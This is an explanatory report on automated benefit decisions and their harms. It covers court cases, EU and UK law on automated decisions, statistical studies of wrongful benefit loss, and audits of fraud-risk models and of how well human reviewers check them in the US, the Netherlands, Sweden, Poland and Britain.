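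Federal law requires an interview before a household can receive SNAP. Missouri conducted most of these interviews by telephone, through call centres so overloaded that people waited for hours or could not get through. The state then denied their applications because they had not been interviewed. In *Holmes v. Knodell*, a federal judge ruled in May 2024 that these practices violated food-assistance and disability law.

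In this case, the telephone queue had the same effect as a bad eligibility rule, though no algorithm had misjudged anyone's income. A reviewer signing off on the denials could have correctly confirmed that each file lacked an interview, so protecting these applicants required someone to answer their calls.

### Keeping the benefit during an appeal

Under *Goldberg*, a state that keeps paying benefits until the full hearing does not have to hold a separate pre-termination hearing. SNAP and Medicaid both allow this when the claimant appeals in time. In the 1980s, Congress gave disability claimants in Eldridge's position a similar option after the Court decided that the Constitution did not require it.

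Continuing payments until the hearing may be the most useful protection in American benefits law for someone who receives the notice and understands it. It protects against both a bad algorithm and an official who approves every cut the algorithm recommends, because the agency's mistake does not take effect until someone independent has heard the case. It does not help people whose applications the agency denies, since they have no existing payment to continue.

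People can also lose this protection by missing a deadline. TennCare gave people 40 days to appeal, but they had to appeal within 20 days to keep their coverage during the process. A person who appealed on day 30 could still win, but had no guarantee of coverage in the meantime. Someone like Davis, whose letters went to another address, could miss both deadlines without knowing they existed.

Carlissa Caudill lost her TennCare coverage even though she met the first deadline. She had severe lung disease and received Supplemental Security Income, a federal payment that automatically qualified her for TennCare, but the software did not detect this. She appealed by telephone in June 2019 and kept her coverage until September, when TennCare closed the appeal because she had not supplied the facts it wanted. In November, after lawyers intervened, TennCare checked its information, accepted that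 she had been eligible and backdated her coverage to fill the two-month gap.

The backdating restored Caudill's coverage on paper, but it could not make up for the treatment she had missed. She had gone without it during those two months, against her doctor's orders, because she could not pay for it. TennCare had also told her that she might have to repay the cost of care she received during an appeal.

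### The word "solely" in Article 22

European law regulates automated decisions through data protection. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects, as ending a benefit clearly does.

For benefits agencies, the most important exception to this right is that a national law can authorise automated decisions if it includes suitable safeguards. The claimant's rights then depend more on that law, whereas if a company relies on a contract or on consent, the GDPR itself entitles the person to human intervention, to give their view and to contest the decision.

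An agency might also avoid Article 22 by having an official approve each decision. If software proposes terminations and the official approves 200 an hour, each one gets 18 seconds. If this approval counts as human decision-making, the termination is no longer based *solely* on automated processing. The claimant would then lose the protections for automated decisions, even though the official's check probably protected nobody.

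In guidance finalised in 2018, European data protection authorities said that an organisation cannot avoid the rule by fabricating human involvement, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result. This is close to the earlier definition of meaningful review. But a claimant who receives a letter with an official's name on it cannot see how long the official spent on the case. The agency holds the records of that and of the override rate.

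### The SCHUFA answer

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score for them. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the lender had made the decision.

The Court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have given people an explanation. The lender's human decision-maker could not have explained the score, and the company that could explain it would have said that it had made no decision.

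The ruling could matter a good deal for benefits. In the Dutch childcare scandal, a high risk score was enough to suspend a family's payments, so the score looks like an automated decision under the Court's reasoning. The ruling is harder to apply to a score that only determines which files an official reads first, at least if payments continue and the official often finds nothing wrong. The judgment concerned a private lender, and "strongly" is open to interpretation. A claimant would have to show how closely officials follow the scores, and again the agency holds the figures needed to show this.

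### SyRI and a law nobody could check

Dutch campaigners had already defeated a government risk system, System Risk Indication (SyRI), on different grounds. SyRI let authorities combine records on work, benefits, taxes, housing and other matters to identify people who might be committing fraud. Officials used it in poorer neighbourhoods. It produced risk reports, which an official had to investigate before anyone lost a benefit.

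In February 2020 the district court in The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The government had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, and people did not automatically learn that the system had flagged them. The court therefore could not check whether the model was discriminatory or whether such a large intrusion was justified. It thought a risk report significantly affected a person's private life even if an official investigated afterwards, but left open whether the report counted as an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

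The later human check did not make SyRI lawful, because people cannot challenge a suspicion they don't know about. Organisations with lawyers had to bring the case. The judgment ended the legal basis for SyRI, but it did not give flagged individuals a hearing or a payment.

### The UK's meaningful human involvement

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

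The wording makes it harder to pass off a nominal signature as a human decision. But the Act also lets organisations make more fully automated decisions than before, provided they inform the person and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions still apply to decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records, and these conditions will often apply to disability benefits.

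These safeguards mostly help claimants after the decision. An agency can stop a payment automatically and offer human intervention later, and the Act does not require it to keep paying in the meantime. The Social Security Act 1998 already allowed a computer to make benefit decisions in place of an official, as long as an official was responsible for operating it, and that official does not have to read the claimant's file before the computer decides.

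### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 deals with public benefits more directly. It classes as high-risk the AI systems that authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" them. That covers most of the decisions described so far, including clawback.

Many of these duties concern design and record-keeping. A supplier has to manage risks, keep technical documentation and build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. The agency must assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority, and public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use the system. An agency that took these duties seriously would avoid the 18-second review. But an agency could produce a training certificate and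 an impact assessment without taking the duties seriously, and a claimant cannot use either document to keep a benefit.

Claimants adversely affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output have a right to a clear explanation from the agency of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even when an official makes or signs off on the final decision. It could have helped the Dutch parents whose questions went unanswered. But claimants have to ask for the explanation, and their payments may already have stopped by then.

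The Act may also miss some of the worst systems. Its definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. That probably excludes Robodebt's averaging and MiDAS's logic trees, which both did more damage than many systems the definition would cover.

The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date for benefits systems is 2 December 2027. Since the right to an explanation depends on a system being classed as high-risk, it is doubtful that claimants can rely on it before then. Systems already in use may have longer, because the Act as adopted in 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030 to make them comply.

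## Statistical studies of what losing benefits does

In *Mathews*, the Supreme Court assumed that most disabled workers could manage until their back pay arrived. Statistics could test an assumption like that, but people who lose benefits are often already poor or ill, so some evictions among them would have happened anyway. Researchers therefore need a comparison group of similar people who kept their benefits, ideally for reasons unrelated to their circumstances.

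### Indiana's county-by-county rollout

In December 2006, Indiana gave IBM a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract to process applications and renewals for SNAP, Medicaid and Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), a cash benefit for poor families with children. The new system reached 12 counties in October 2007, 27 more in March 2008 and another 20 that May. It worked so badly that the state stopped the rollout in January 2009, when 59 of its 92 counties had converted. That December, the state decided to end the contract. *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) compares the converted counties with the rest.

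Before the change, a local caseworker had guided each family through the process. IBM put the work into a computerised queue, and claimants reached a different operator every time they called, if they got through. Staff often treated a mistake on a form as a refusal to cooperate, and their notices did not identify the mistake. Unprocessed or lost documents grew from about 11,000 in December 2007 to nearly 283,000 by early 2009. According to the state's later lawsuit against IBM, one woman lost her Medicaid and then her SNAP because she missed a renewal interview while in hospital with terminal cancer, even though she had called to explain.

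Under the contract, the state still made the final decision on eligibility, so human sign-off formally remained. But claimants had lost the person who helped them get the paperwork right before that decision.

Wu and Meyer used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in one group with the change in another. Suppose a converted county and an unconverted one each start with 1,000 SNAP recipients. A recession raises enrolment to 1,100 in the unconverted county, while enrolment in the converted county falls to 935. The converted county's enrolment has fallen by 6.5 per cent, but it is 15 per cent below the 1,100 it would have reached if it had grown at the unconverted county's rate.

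The method assumes that the two sets of counties would otherwise have followed parallel trends. Their SNAP enrolment had done so for 18 years, through several recessions. Wu and Meyer left out the two most populous counties, which were too different from the converted ones to serve as a comparison.

| Programme | People enrolled after one year | Average over three years | About six years after the rollout began |
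|---|---|---|---|
| SNAP | 15% lower | 10.1% lower | 3% lower, not statistically significant |
| TANF | 24% lower | 19.0% lower | No difference |
| Medicaid | 4% lower | 2.8% lower | 2% lower |

By the end, SNAP had recovered about four-fifths of its first-year loss and Medicaid only half, although IBM's system had been gone for four years. The Medicaid result is the least certain. IBM converted counties in groups, so the 59 counties are not 59 independent tests. When Wu and Meyer allowed for this, the three-year falls in SNAP and TANF were still significant at the 10 per cent level, a fairly loose standard, but the fall in Medicaid was not.

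### Who dropped out

The system had different effects on people applying for SNAP and people renewing it. New recipients in the converted counties were poorer than the comparison would predict, which implies that better-off applicants had given up. But the people who left SNAP also had past incomes 7.9 per cent lower than predicted. Their disability rates were 5.1 per cent higher, and they had been on SNAP 9.3 per cent longer. At renewal, the system tended to remove people who had relied on the benefit for a long time and had less to fall back on.

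How often people had to renew their benefits seems to have mattered a great deal. TANF families had to prove their eligibility every six months, and Medicaid recipients typically once a year. Among people who had received all three benefits before the rollout, TANF enrolment fell by 11.5 per cent, SNAP by 4.2 per cent and Medicaid hardly at all. Since these were the same people, differences in poverty or education cannot explain the gap between programmes.

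Wu and Meyer measured enrolment and benefits paid. Their results don't show how many of the people who dropped out were still eligible at the time, or how many went into debt, became ill or lost their homes.

### The effect of a late interview

Homonoff and Somerville came closer to isolating wrongful loss. They studied SNAP households that had to attend an interview to renew their benefit. Those with interviews later in the month had less time to reschedule a missed appointment. If renewal removed only ineligible households, the interview date would not affect renewal rates. In the published version, *Program Recertification Costs*, later dates reduced successful renewals by 22 per cent, and the additional households that lost SNAP were as needy as the average participant.

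These households lost an average of $600 in benefits over the following year. Most returned to SNAP quickly, but a quarter stayed off for more than a year, so the average shows little about the worst cases. For example, if the three-quarters who returned sooner had lost $200 each, the rest would have lost an average of $1,800.

As in Missouri, an official's sign-off would not have helped, because the households really had missed their interviews.

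### Any loss and wrongful loss

Most studies of what happens after a benefit ends include everyone who lost it, whether or not the agency was right. They can therefore understate the harm to people who were wrongly cut off. Suppose 1,000 people leave a programme, 600 because they found better-paid work and 400 because the agency made a mistake, and that losing the benefit causes 5 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second to fall behind on rent. That is 30 people in the first group and 120 in the second, so a study of all 1,000 would find an effect of 15 per cent, half the effect on those wrongly cut off.

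The error can also be in the opposite direction. An agency may restore a wrongly stopped payment within weeks, while someone who has become ineligible but is still poor never gets their payment back. A wrongful decision can also do harm that a lawful one does not, for instance by labelling a parent a fraudster.

### Dutch children in care

The most contested statistics of this kind concern the children of parents caught up in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Between 2015 and the end of 2021, 1,675 of these children went into care, and 555 were still not home by then, according to GGZ Totaal's *toeslagenaffaire 1675 uithuisgeplaatste kinderen 555 zijn nog steeds niet thuis*. The 1,675 were just under 3 per cent of the victims' nearly 60,000 children. The count omits earlier placements and many that parents accepted without a court order, and it doesn't show how many children would have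 gone into care anyway.

*Jeugdbescherming en de toeslagenaffaire* (2022), by the Dutch statistics office CBS, examined whether the scandal had played a part in child-protection measures, which are court orders that put a family under supervision or transfer custody to a guardian. The data did not allow a separate analysis of out-of-home placements.

CBS needed to know when each family's trouble began, but had a reliable date for only about 7,500 of the more than 25,000 recognised victims. Of these, it could use only those first harmed between 2012 and 2018. It then estimated each parent's likelihood of becoming a victim from characteristics such as income, single parenthood and unpaid health-insurance premiums. It paired each victim with a parent who had a similar likelihood, the same origin and the same number of children, but whom the authorities had not recognised as a victim. Each group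 contained 4,100 households.

In the three years after the tax authority's first wrongful correction, about 4 per cent of households in each group had a child-protection measure, compared with about 1 per cent of childcare benefit households in general. The victims' families had also had more measures than other families in the year before the correction, which CBS attributed to circumstances such as low income and single parenthood.

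CBS estimated the effect of becoming a victim at 0.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.6 points. The usual 95 per cent range is therefore:

- lower end: 0.1 − 1.96 × 0.6 = about −1.1 points
- upper end: 0.1 + 1.96 × 0.6 = about +1.3 points

At the upper end, about 50 more of the 4,100 families would have a measure, an increase of roughly a third. The study makes a very large average effect unlikely, but it cannot rule out one that would matter a great deal to the families concerned.

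A heading in the original summary went further than the numbers could support, stating that becoming a victim did not increase the chance of a measure. In January 2023 CBS changed the heading to say that it had found no evidence of an average increase, according to Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Addendum bij brief Bevindingen Inspectie JenV onderzoek naar kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire en jeugdbescherming*. CBS left the report's content and conclusions unchanged, although a speaker in the parliamentary debate *Tijdelijke wet uitwisseling persoonsgegevens UHP KOT* described the change as withdrawing a conclusion.

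### Why parents dispute the reading

For *Erfenis van onrecht* (2025), the independent Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen interviewed parents and children about the benefits scandal and the placement of children in care. The commission concluded that in almost all the families it spoke to, the scandal had eventually led to a child going into care. Many of these families had lived quietly before or could have kept their problems under control. One parent said that denying a link between the scandal and the placements was like telling a mother it was her own fault after all.

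There were also doubts about the statistics. In *Verzoek extra expert (prof. Richard Gill) bij gesprek over uithuisplaatsingen*, Kwint, Azarkan and Omtzigt (2023) asked for parliament's justice committee to hear Gill, a statistician who had criticised the study. CBS acknowledged that it did not know how much each family had been told to repay. Its analysis treated a demand for €1,500 the same as one for €50,000, so the average could hide a serious effect among families with the largest debts. CBS found no significant effect when it checked low-income families, single parents and people with a migration background separately.

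Another possible problem is that the comparison group included victims whom nobody had yet recognised. The matching deliberately selected parents who resembled victims, and the authorities recognised thousands more victims after CBS drew its sample. Unrecognised victims in the comparison group would make the two groups look more alike than they should.

The commission's evidence, by contrast, may overstate the scandal's effect. It concentrated on families whose children had gone into care, and people looking back on a disaster may attribute more to it than a comparison would support. Still, the two findings are compatible. If the scandal led to a child protection measure in 1 per cent of victims' families, that would be about 250 of the 25,000 families recognised by mid-2022. All 250 could have given the commission truthful accounts, and CBS could still have found no significant average effect.

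A study by the Dutch judiciary found that money problems were never the sole ground for placing a child in care, according to Advocatie (2025), though the judiciary acknowledged that this gave only a limited picture. A court file may record conflict between the parents but omit the debt that started it, so case files do not settle whether money problems contributed to a placement.

### The order in which harms arrive

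Individual cases show what happens while someone waits for a correction, though not how common the harm is. KFF Health News' *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan's Disabled*, an investigation that NPR also published in July 2026, describes Marie Noon, who has a rare inflammatory disease and takes eight medicines a day. After losing her private insurance, she applied in August 2025 for a form of Medicaid for disabled people who work.

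In September the state refused, saying she earned too much and was not disabled. According to her lawyer, the state already had information showing her disability, but its computer system did not recognise it and so applied the wrong income rule. For some disabled people, Medicaid should count only half of earnings. If the limit were $2,000 a month, someone earning $3,000 would qualify under that rule, because only $1,500 would count, but not if the system counted all of it.

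Noon had to pay for her medicines straight away, without knowing whether they would cost $50 or $500 that month. Then she cut back on doctor visits to avoid the bills. She spent months challenging the decision, and the state approved her in January. As a new applicant, she had no existing coverage to keep during an appeal.

Backdated coverage could, in principle, refund what Noon spent on prescriptions, but it could not replace the appointments she missed, and nobody can easily tell what a doctor would have found at them. Noon, a former bank manager, wanted to give up several times even with a lawyer's help. People who do give up may never appear in an agency's figures as wrongly denied.

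For Lilly Livingston, a young Texan with Down syndrome, the timing of treatment was even more important. She was recovering from major jaw surgery in 2023 when, according to her mother, the state cut off her full Medicaid coverage and put her in a programme for cancer screening and family planning. She had relied on Medicaid for speech and occupational therapy. Texas admits that it enrolled her in the wrong programme but says her Medicaid never lapsed. Her lawyer insists that it did, and argues that checking the system three years later may not show what she went through. If an agency restores coverage retroactively, as Tennessee did for Carlissa Caudill, a researcher who relies on enrolment records could miss the gap.

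The harm to the Dutch families developed over years. According to the commission, the debts caused financial stress, which led to mental illness, lost jobs and conflict between parents. These problems damaged relationships with the children and contributed to placements. Many of the children never finished their education, and some have lasting mental health problems. The commission thought the placements would probably not have happened if someone had stabilised the families sooner, so an early refund might have interrupted this sequence. A refund after the placement could clear the debt but could not undo the years of separation. In June 2025 the cabinet agreed that these children should receive recognition of their own and support for their future, according to the Eerste Kamer.

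Michigan says it knows of no widespread problem with disability-based eligibility, and Deloitte, the consulting firm that runs the system, says it found no fault causing routine denials. Enrolment in the Medicaid category that includes disabled people fell by 10 per cent over about four years, which the state attributes partly to renewals after the pandemic. Without a comparison like Indiana's, researchers cannot tell from the fall how many people the system wrongly excluded. In Texas, where there is a more direct count, federal auditors reported that system errors had removed about 100,000 eligible people from Medicaid, according to KFF Health News. The count does not cover what happened to those people's health.

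### Why nobody can count the deaths

Neither Wu and Meyer nor CBS measured deaths, and many systems affect too few people for a study to detect an effect on deaths. If 5 in every 1,000 claimants die in an ordinary year, about five of the roughly 1,000 Australians whose payments a computer unlawfully cancelled would die in a year anyway. If the cancellations raised the risk by 20 per cent, one more would die, but the yearly total could easily vary by more than that through chance.

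Robodebt was large enough to avoid this problem. At the same death rate, about 2,165 of its 433,000 debtors would die in an ordinary year, and a 20 per cent increase would add 433 deaths. But a fair comparison group is hard to find, because the system targeted people whose tax and benefit records did not match. Many of them had irregular work, which may itself be associated with worse health.

Multiplying an estimate of how many deaths follow the loss of a benefit by the number of people a system cut off would assume that losing health insurance for a year, having a payment stopped for a fortnight and receiving a false debt notice all carry the same risk. The result also would not show which deaths the system had caused.

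## Audits of running systems and records of what staff do with them

Researchers who study the effects of losing a benefit usually have to wait until people have lost it. Auditors can check whom a model flags and how often the flags are right while an agency is still using it. Staff records can then show what officials did about the flags. The agency usually holds both the data needed for an audit and the staff records, so outsiders often depend on leaks, lawsuits or freedom-of-information requests.

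### Why most flags can be wrong

Serious rule breaches are fairly rare in most benefit programmes, which makes them hard to identify, even with a good model. Suppose a city pays benefits to 100,000 people, of whom 2 per cent are in breach. A model flags 80 per cent of those people and, by mistake, 10 per cent of everyone else.

- true flags: 80 per cent of 2,000 = 1,600
- false flags: 10 per cent of 98,000 = 9,800
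- share of flags that are right: 1,600 ÷ 11,400 = about 14 per cent

Six out of every seven people the model flags have done nothing wrong, yet a vendor could truthfully advertise that it classifies almost 90 per cent of the 100,000 people correctly.

The flags would still be useful to an investigator, who would find a breach in 14 of every 100 flagged people, compared with 2 of every 100 people checked at random. Whether the false flags matter depends on what the agency does next. If an official looks at the file and closes it, the 9,800 people wrongly flagged may never notice. If the agency stops their payments first, as the Dutch tax authority did with childcare benefits, 9,800 households lose income despite having committed no breach.

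Catching more people in breach barely raises the share of flags that are correct. If a model flagged all 2,000 people in breach and still made 9,800 false flags, 17 per cent of its flags would be correct. Cutting false flags from 10 per cent of innocent people to 1 per cent, without catching any more people in breach, would raise that share to 62 per cent.

### Rotterdam's 315 inputs

Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules, and investigated people near the top of the list. The non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED obtained the model and published their analysis in 2023.

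The model combined 500 decision trees, each a branching series of tests on a person's data. It used 315 inputs, including age, sex, number of children, command of Dutch and caseworkers' impressions of the claimant. The city had trained it on 12,707 past investigations.

Because the journalists had access to the model itself, they could invent a claimant, change one characteristic at a time and see how the score changed. Being a woman, having children and speaking poor Dutch each raised it. This is very direct evidence of unequal treatment, but it can't show whether the higher scores were justified. That would require knowing how often each group broke the rules, and the training data covered only people the city had already chosen to investigate. Any unfairness in those choices could have carried over into the scores, as with the Dutch childcare model.

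An AI ethics researcher who looked at Rotterdam's own performance results for WIRED thought the model was close to random guessing. If so, the city was putting some groups under more suspicion for very little benefit. Its audit office had warned in 2021 that the model could produce biased results, and Rotterdam stopped using it that year.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam knew about these problems and tried to avoid them. Its model, Smart Check, was meant to select the new welfare applications that needed a closer look, a choice caseworkers had been making themselves. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* had access to the model and its test results, and described the project in 2025.

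The developers used only 15 characteristics and left out nationality, sex and age. They chose a type of model whose scoring a person can read, and trained it on about 3,400 earlier investigations. In tests, the model still wrongly flagged migrants more often than Dutch nationals, because other characteristics can partly stand in for the ones left out. The developers then reweighted the training data, making some past cases count more and others less, until the wrongful flags were spread more evenly.

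In spring 2023 the city ran the reweighted model on about 1,600 real applications over three months. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. It would also have sent more people for investigation than caseworkers did, without being better at finding problems. The alderman in charge ended the project later that year, after the city had spent roughly half a million euros.

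Reweighting had made the model fair to the people in the old files, but different people applied in 2023. The pilot's numbers were also small when divided by sex and nationality, so chance may explain part of the reversal. Still, a city that had checked this model only against historical data would have launched it.

The council that represents welfare claimants in Amsterdam had opposed Smart Check throughout. It objected to treating applicants as suspects at all, a problem that reweighting could not have fixed. Ending the pilot left the selection to caseworkers, who have biases of their own, so it didn't make the process fair either.

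### Sweden's random sample

Sweden's social insurance agency scored parents who claimed a benefit for staying at home with a sick child. It refused to release the details, but Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet obtained data from a government inspectorate and published their findings in 2024. The data covered about 6,000 people whom the agency had selected for investigation in 2017, about 1,000 of them at random.

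Unlike Rotterdam's data, the random group showed roughly how many honest parents there were in each part of the population, so the journalists could work out which honest parents the model tended to flag. The model was more likely to wrongly flag women, people with a foreign background, low earners and people without a degree. The agency rejected the criticism and stressed that its investigators, not the model, made the decisions.

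### Britain's model for benefit advances

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has published more about one of its models than most agencies do. People who apply for Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, can ask for an advance to cover their bills until the first payment arrives. The model estimates how likely each request is to be fraudulent, and an employee decides whether to pay the ones it scores as high-risk. DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in 2024–25, according to its fairness assessment *Universal Credit Advances Model* (July 2025).

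Staff receive a mix of high-risk requests and others drawn at random. They don't see the score, and nobody tells them that the model picked the case, according to the department's transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*. The department compares the two groups and says the model is about three times better at finding fraud than random selection.

A model that is three times better than chance can still be wrong about most of the people it flags, as the model in the invented city was at seven times better. If staff refused 2 per cent of the random requests, they would refuse 6 per cent of the flagged ones, and the other 94 per cent would have waited for no reason. The median wait for flagged requests is one day longer than for requests the system approves automatically, though the median doesn't show how long the longest waits were. Government Transformation's *DWP turns to tech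 to tackle benefit fraud* reports that the DWP model has been credited with saving £4.4 million since 2022.

An internal analysis from February 2024, which became public only later, found statistically significant disparities for every characteristic it covered, including age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The legal charity Public Law Project complained in *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* that the report had mentioned a fairness analysis but said only that the results raised no "immediate concerns". Parliament's Public Accounts Committee then concluded that the department "has not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning", according to the charity's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems, says committee*.

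The 2025 assessment compares how often the model flagged each group with how often staff then refused payment. Applicants under 35 were flagged more often than those aged 35 to 44, and staff refused more of their flagged requests. For some other age groups, the model flagged more people but was right less often, which DWP took to mean the model was not working as well as expected. DWP found "minimal concerns" of discrimination overall and decided to retrain the model.

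Age was the only legally protected characteristic the assessment could measure. Too few of the people flagged had answered the optional questions on topics such as ethnicity, so the assessment does not show whether the model treats ethnic groups differently.

The result for nationality is harder to interpret. The model flagged foreign nationals more often than UK nationals, but staff refused the same share of flagged requests from each group. For example, if each group made 1,000 requests, the model flagged 50 from UK nationals and 100 from foreign nationals, and staff refused 20 per cent of both, they would refuse 10 flagged requests from UK nationals and 20 from foreign nationals.

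- UK nationals: 10 refused, 40 delayed and then paid
- foreign nationals: 20 refused, 80 delayed and then paid

Flags are equally reliable for foreign and UK nationals, as they would be if fraud were twice as common among foreign nationals. But an honest foreign national is about twice as likely as an honest UK national to face a delay. The department treated the pattern as a reason to retrain the model. If fraud rates differ between groups, though, an imperfect model generally can't make its flags equally reliable, delay honest people at equal rates and catch the same share of fraud in each group. Someone has to choose which of these matters most, and the people who are delayed rarely have a say in that choice.

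All these figures also depend on staff decisions. The department counts a flag as correct if an employee refused to pay, so a wrongful refusal makes the model look more accurate.

### The 2026 test on Universal Credit reviews

In October 2026 a Conservative MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation in each year since 2023, how many of those referrals had been upheld, and what the rates were for different groups. The minister gave none of these figures and replied that the department does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026).

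The following month, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to choose existing Universal Credit claims for review, and that staff would make all the decisions. The two statements are compatible because, officially, a Targeted Case Review checks whether a claim is accurate and is not a fraud investigation. The distinction may matter little to a claimant who has to find several months of bank statements.

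The new test carries more risk for claimants than the advances model. A wrongly flagged advance means a delay at the start of a claim, while a review concerns payments that a household is already living on, which can stop if the claimant doesn't respond. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* reports that the department's internal documents also showed disparities in several pilot tools. The campaign group opposes these systems, but its claim is based on the department's own analyses.

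### Poland's three profiles

British officials rely on the employee who makes the final decision, whom the fairness assessment calls "the ultimate safeguard". Poland's experience suggests that such a safeguard may do little.

From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles. The software scored 24 pieces of information about each person, some from the register and some from an interview. The profile determined what help the person could get. About a third of people were placed in the third profile, which excluded them from most training and job subsidies.

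Clerks could change the assigned profile if they disagreed with it. They did so in 0.58 per cent of cases, according to figures that the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, obtained and published. Clerks told researchers that they lacked time, worried about how their superiors would react and assumed that the computer was more objective than they were.

Some clerks disagreed with the software in another way, by rephrasing the questions or adjusting the answers until it produced the profile they thought right. These cases were not recorded as overrides, even though the clerk had effectively made the decision, so the official figure understates how much clerks intervened. The practice also meant that people's treatment depended on which clerk they met. Poland abolished the profiles in 2019, after its constitutional court ruled that the government had no proper legal basis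 for collecting the data.

### What a low override rate can mean

Even without the hidden adjustments, 0.58 per cent would not prove that the clerks were idle, because the software might have assigned nearly everyone to the right profile. The override rate is roughly the share of proposals that are wrong multiplied by the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, plus any correct proposals that the reviewer spoils. Very different combinations can give the same result:

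| | Accurate model, careful reviewer | Poor model, idle reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong proposals | 110 | 3,000 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 100 | 100 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong decisions that take effect | 10 | 2,900 |

An agency could tell these apart by having experienced staff decide a random sample of the cases again from the original documents, without seeing the machine's proposal or the first reviewer's decision. The staff would disagree with about 10 in 10,000 final decisions in the first column and 2,900 in the second. The sample has to include cases that nobody appealed.

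Planting cases with known errors is cheaper. If an agency added 100 such cases to the queue, the careful reviewer in the table would catch about 91 of them and the idle one about 3. Logs of how long each official spent on a case and which documents they opened also help, though an official can spend ten minutes on a case without thinking about it.

Sometimes the base rate is enough to show, without further study, that human review is failing. In the invented city, where 14 per cent of flags are right, a reviewer doing the job properly would clear the other 86 per cent. If that reviewer cleared only 1 per cent, the agency would be penalising thousands of innocent people.

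Britain's random control cases partly achieve this. Staff don't know which requests the model flagged, so they can't be refusing them simply because of the flag. If they refuse three times as many flagged requests as random ones, something in the files must explain the difference. But according to the DWP record, the model was trained on the outcomes of past requests. If staff had tended to refuse a certain kind of honest applicant, the model would flag more of them, staff would go on refusing them, and the model would look accurate. Only evidence independent of these decisions, such as a later investigation of a sample of refusals, would expose the mistake.

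### Child benefit and the missing return flights

In 2025, the British tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), suspended child benefit payments to about 23,500 families and wrote to ask whether they still lived in the country. It acted on a data match that no one had yet checked. Families generally lose the benefit if they leave the UK for more than about eight weeks, so HMRC had compared its claims with the Home Office's records of international travel to find people who had apparently left and not come back.

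The travel records had many gaps. Someone who flew out of Belfast and home through Dublin appeared to have emigrated, because there are no routine passport checks on the border between Ireland and Northern Ireland. Others had booked a flight but never taken it. The Guardian and The Detail, a news site in Belfast, began reporting these cases that autumn, and thousands of the families turned out to be living in the UK and entitled to the money.

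HMRC held payroll records that could have prevented many of these mistakes, because someone whose British employer deducts tax from their wages every month has probably not emigrated. According to The Guardian, HMRC checked these records during a pilot but dropped the check when it expanded the scheme. After the errors became public, it apologised, brought the check back and promised to give families a month to reply before it stopped their payments.

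An official signing off on each suspension with only the travel record would have seen a departure and no return, and would probably have approved it. The payroll check was a better safeguard than this sign-off because it added a second source of evidence. The month's notice also protects families for whom both sets of records are misleading, for instance because the parent is not in paid work, if the letter reaches them.

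### The cost of disagreeing with Avola

Some agencies make it harder for staff to disagree with the computer than to agree with it. In one Dutch city, caseworkers use a program called Avola to help decide who is eligible for welfare. It applies the legal rules to an applicant's data and recommends a result. The city emphasises in its public register of algorithms that the caseworker has the final say.

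In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues consulted eight people about the tool and its entry in the register. Four worked for the city, which the paper does not name, two for a municipal ombudsman and two for civil society groups. Six of the eight also annotated a map of the system and the bodies that oversee it. A legal adviser who did not work for the city pointed out that the register could not show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. They might be short of time. They might also have to write a report justifying any departure from Avola's recommendation, which quality-control staff then check, but no report if they agree with it.

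Such a rule could expose favouritism or carelessness in departures from the software's recommendations, but it checks only one kind of mistake. A caseworker will have to answer for overruling a correct recommendation but probably not for accepting a wrong one. A consultant's plan for Michigan's unemployment system had the same flaw, since examiners would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with the computer. An agency could remove the imbalance by requiring a short reason for every decision to refuse a benefit, whatever the software recommended.

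De Troya and colleagues imagine a case in which an applicant's entry in the population register is out of date. Avola applies the law correctly to the wrong facts and recommends refusal, and the caseworker trusts it because it "implements the law". Any complaint goes to the caseworker responsible for the case. The city wrote in its own impact assessment that errors happened but were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them, and that nobody tracked error rates.

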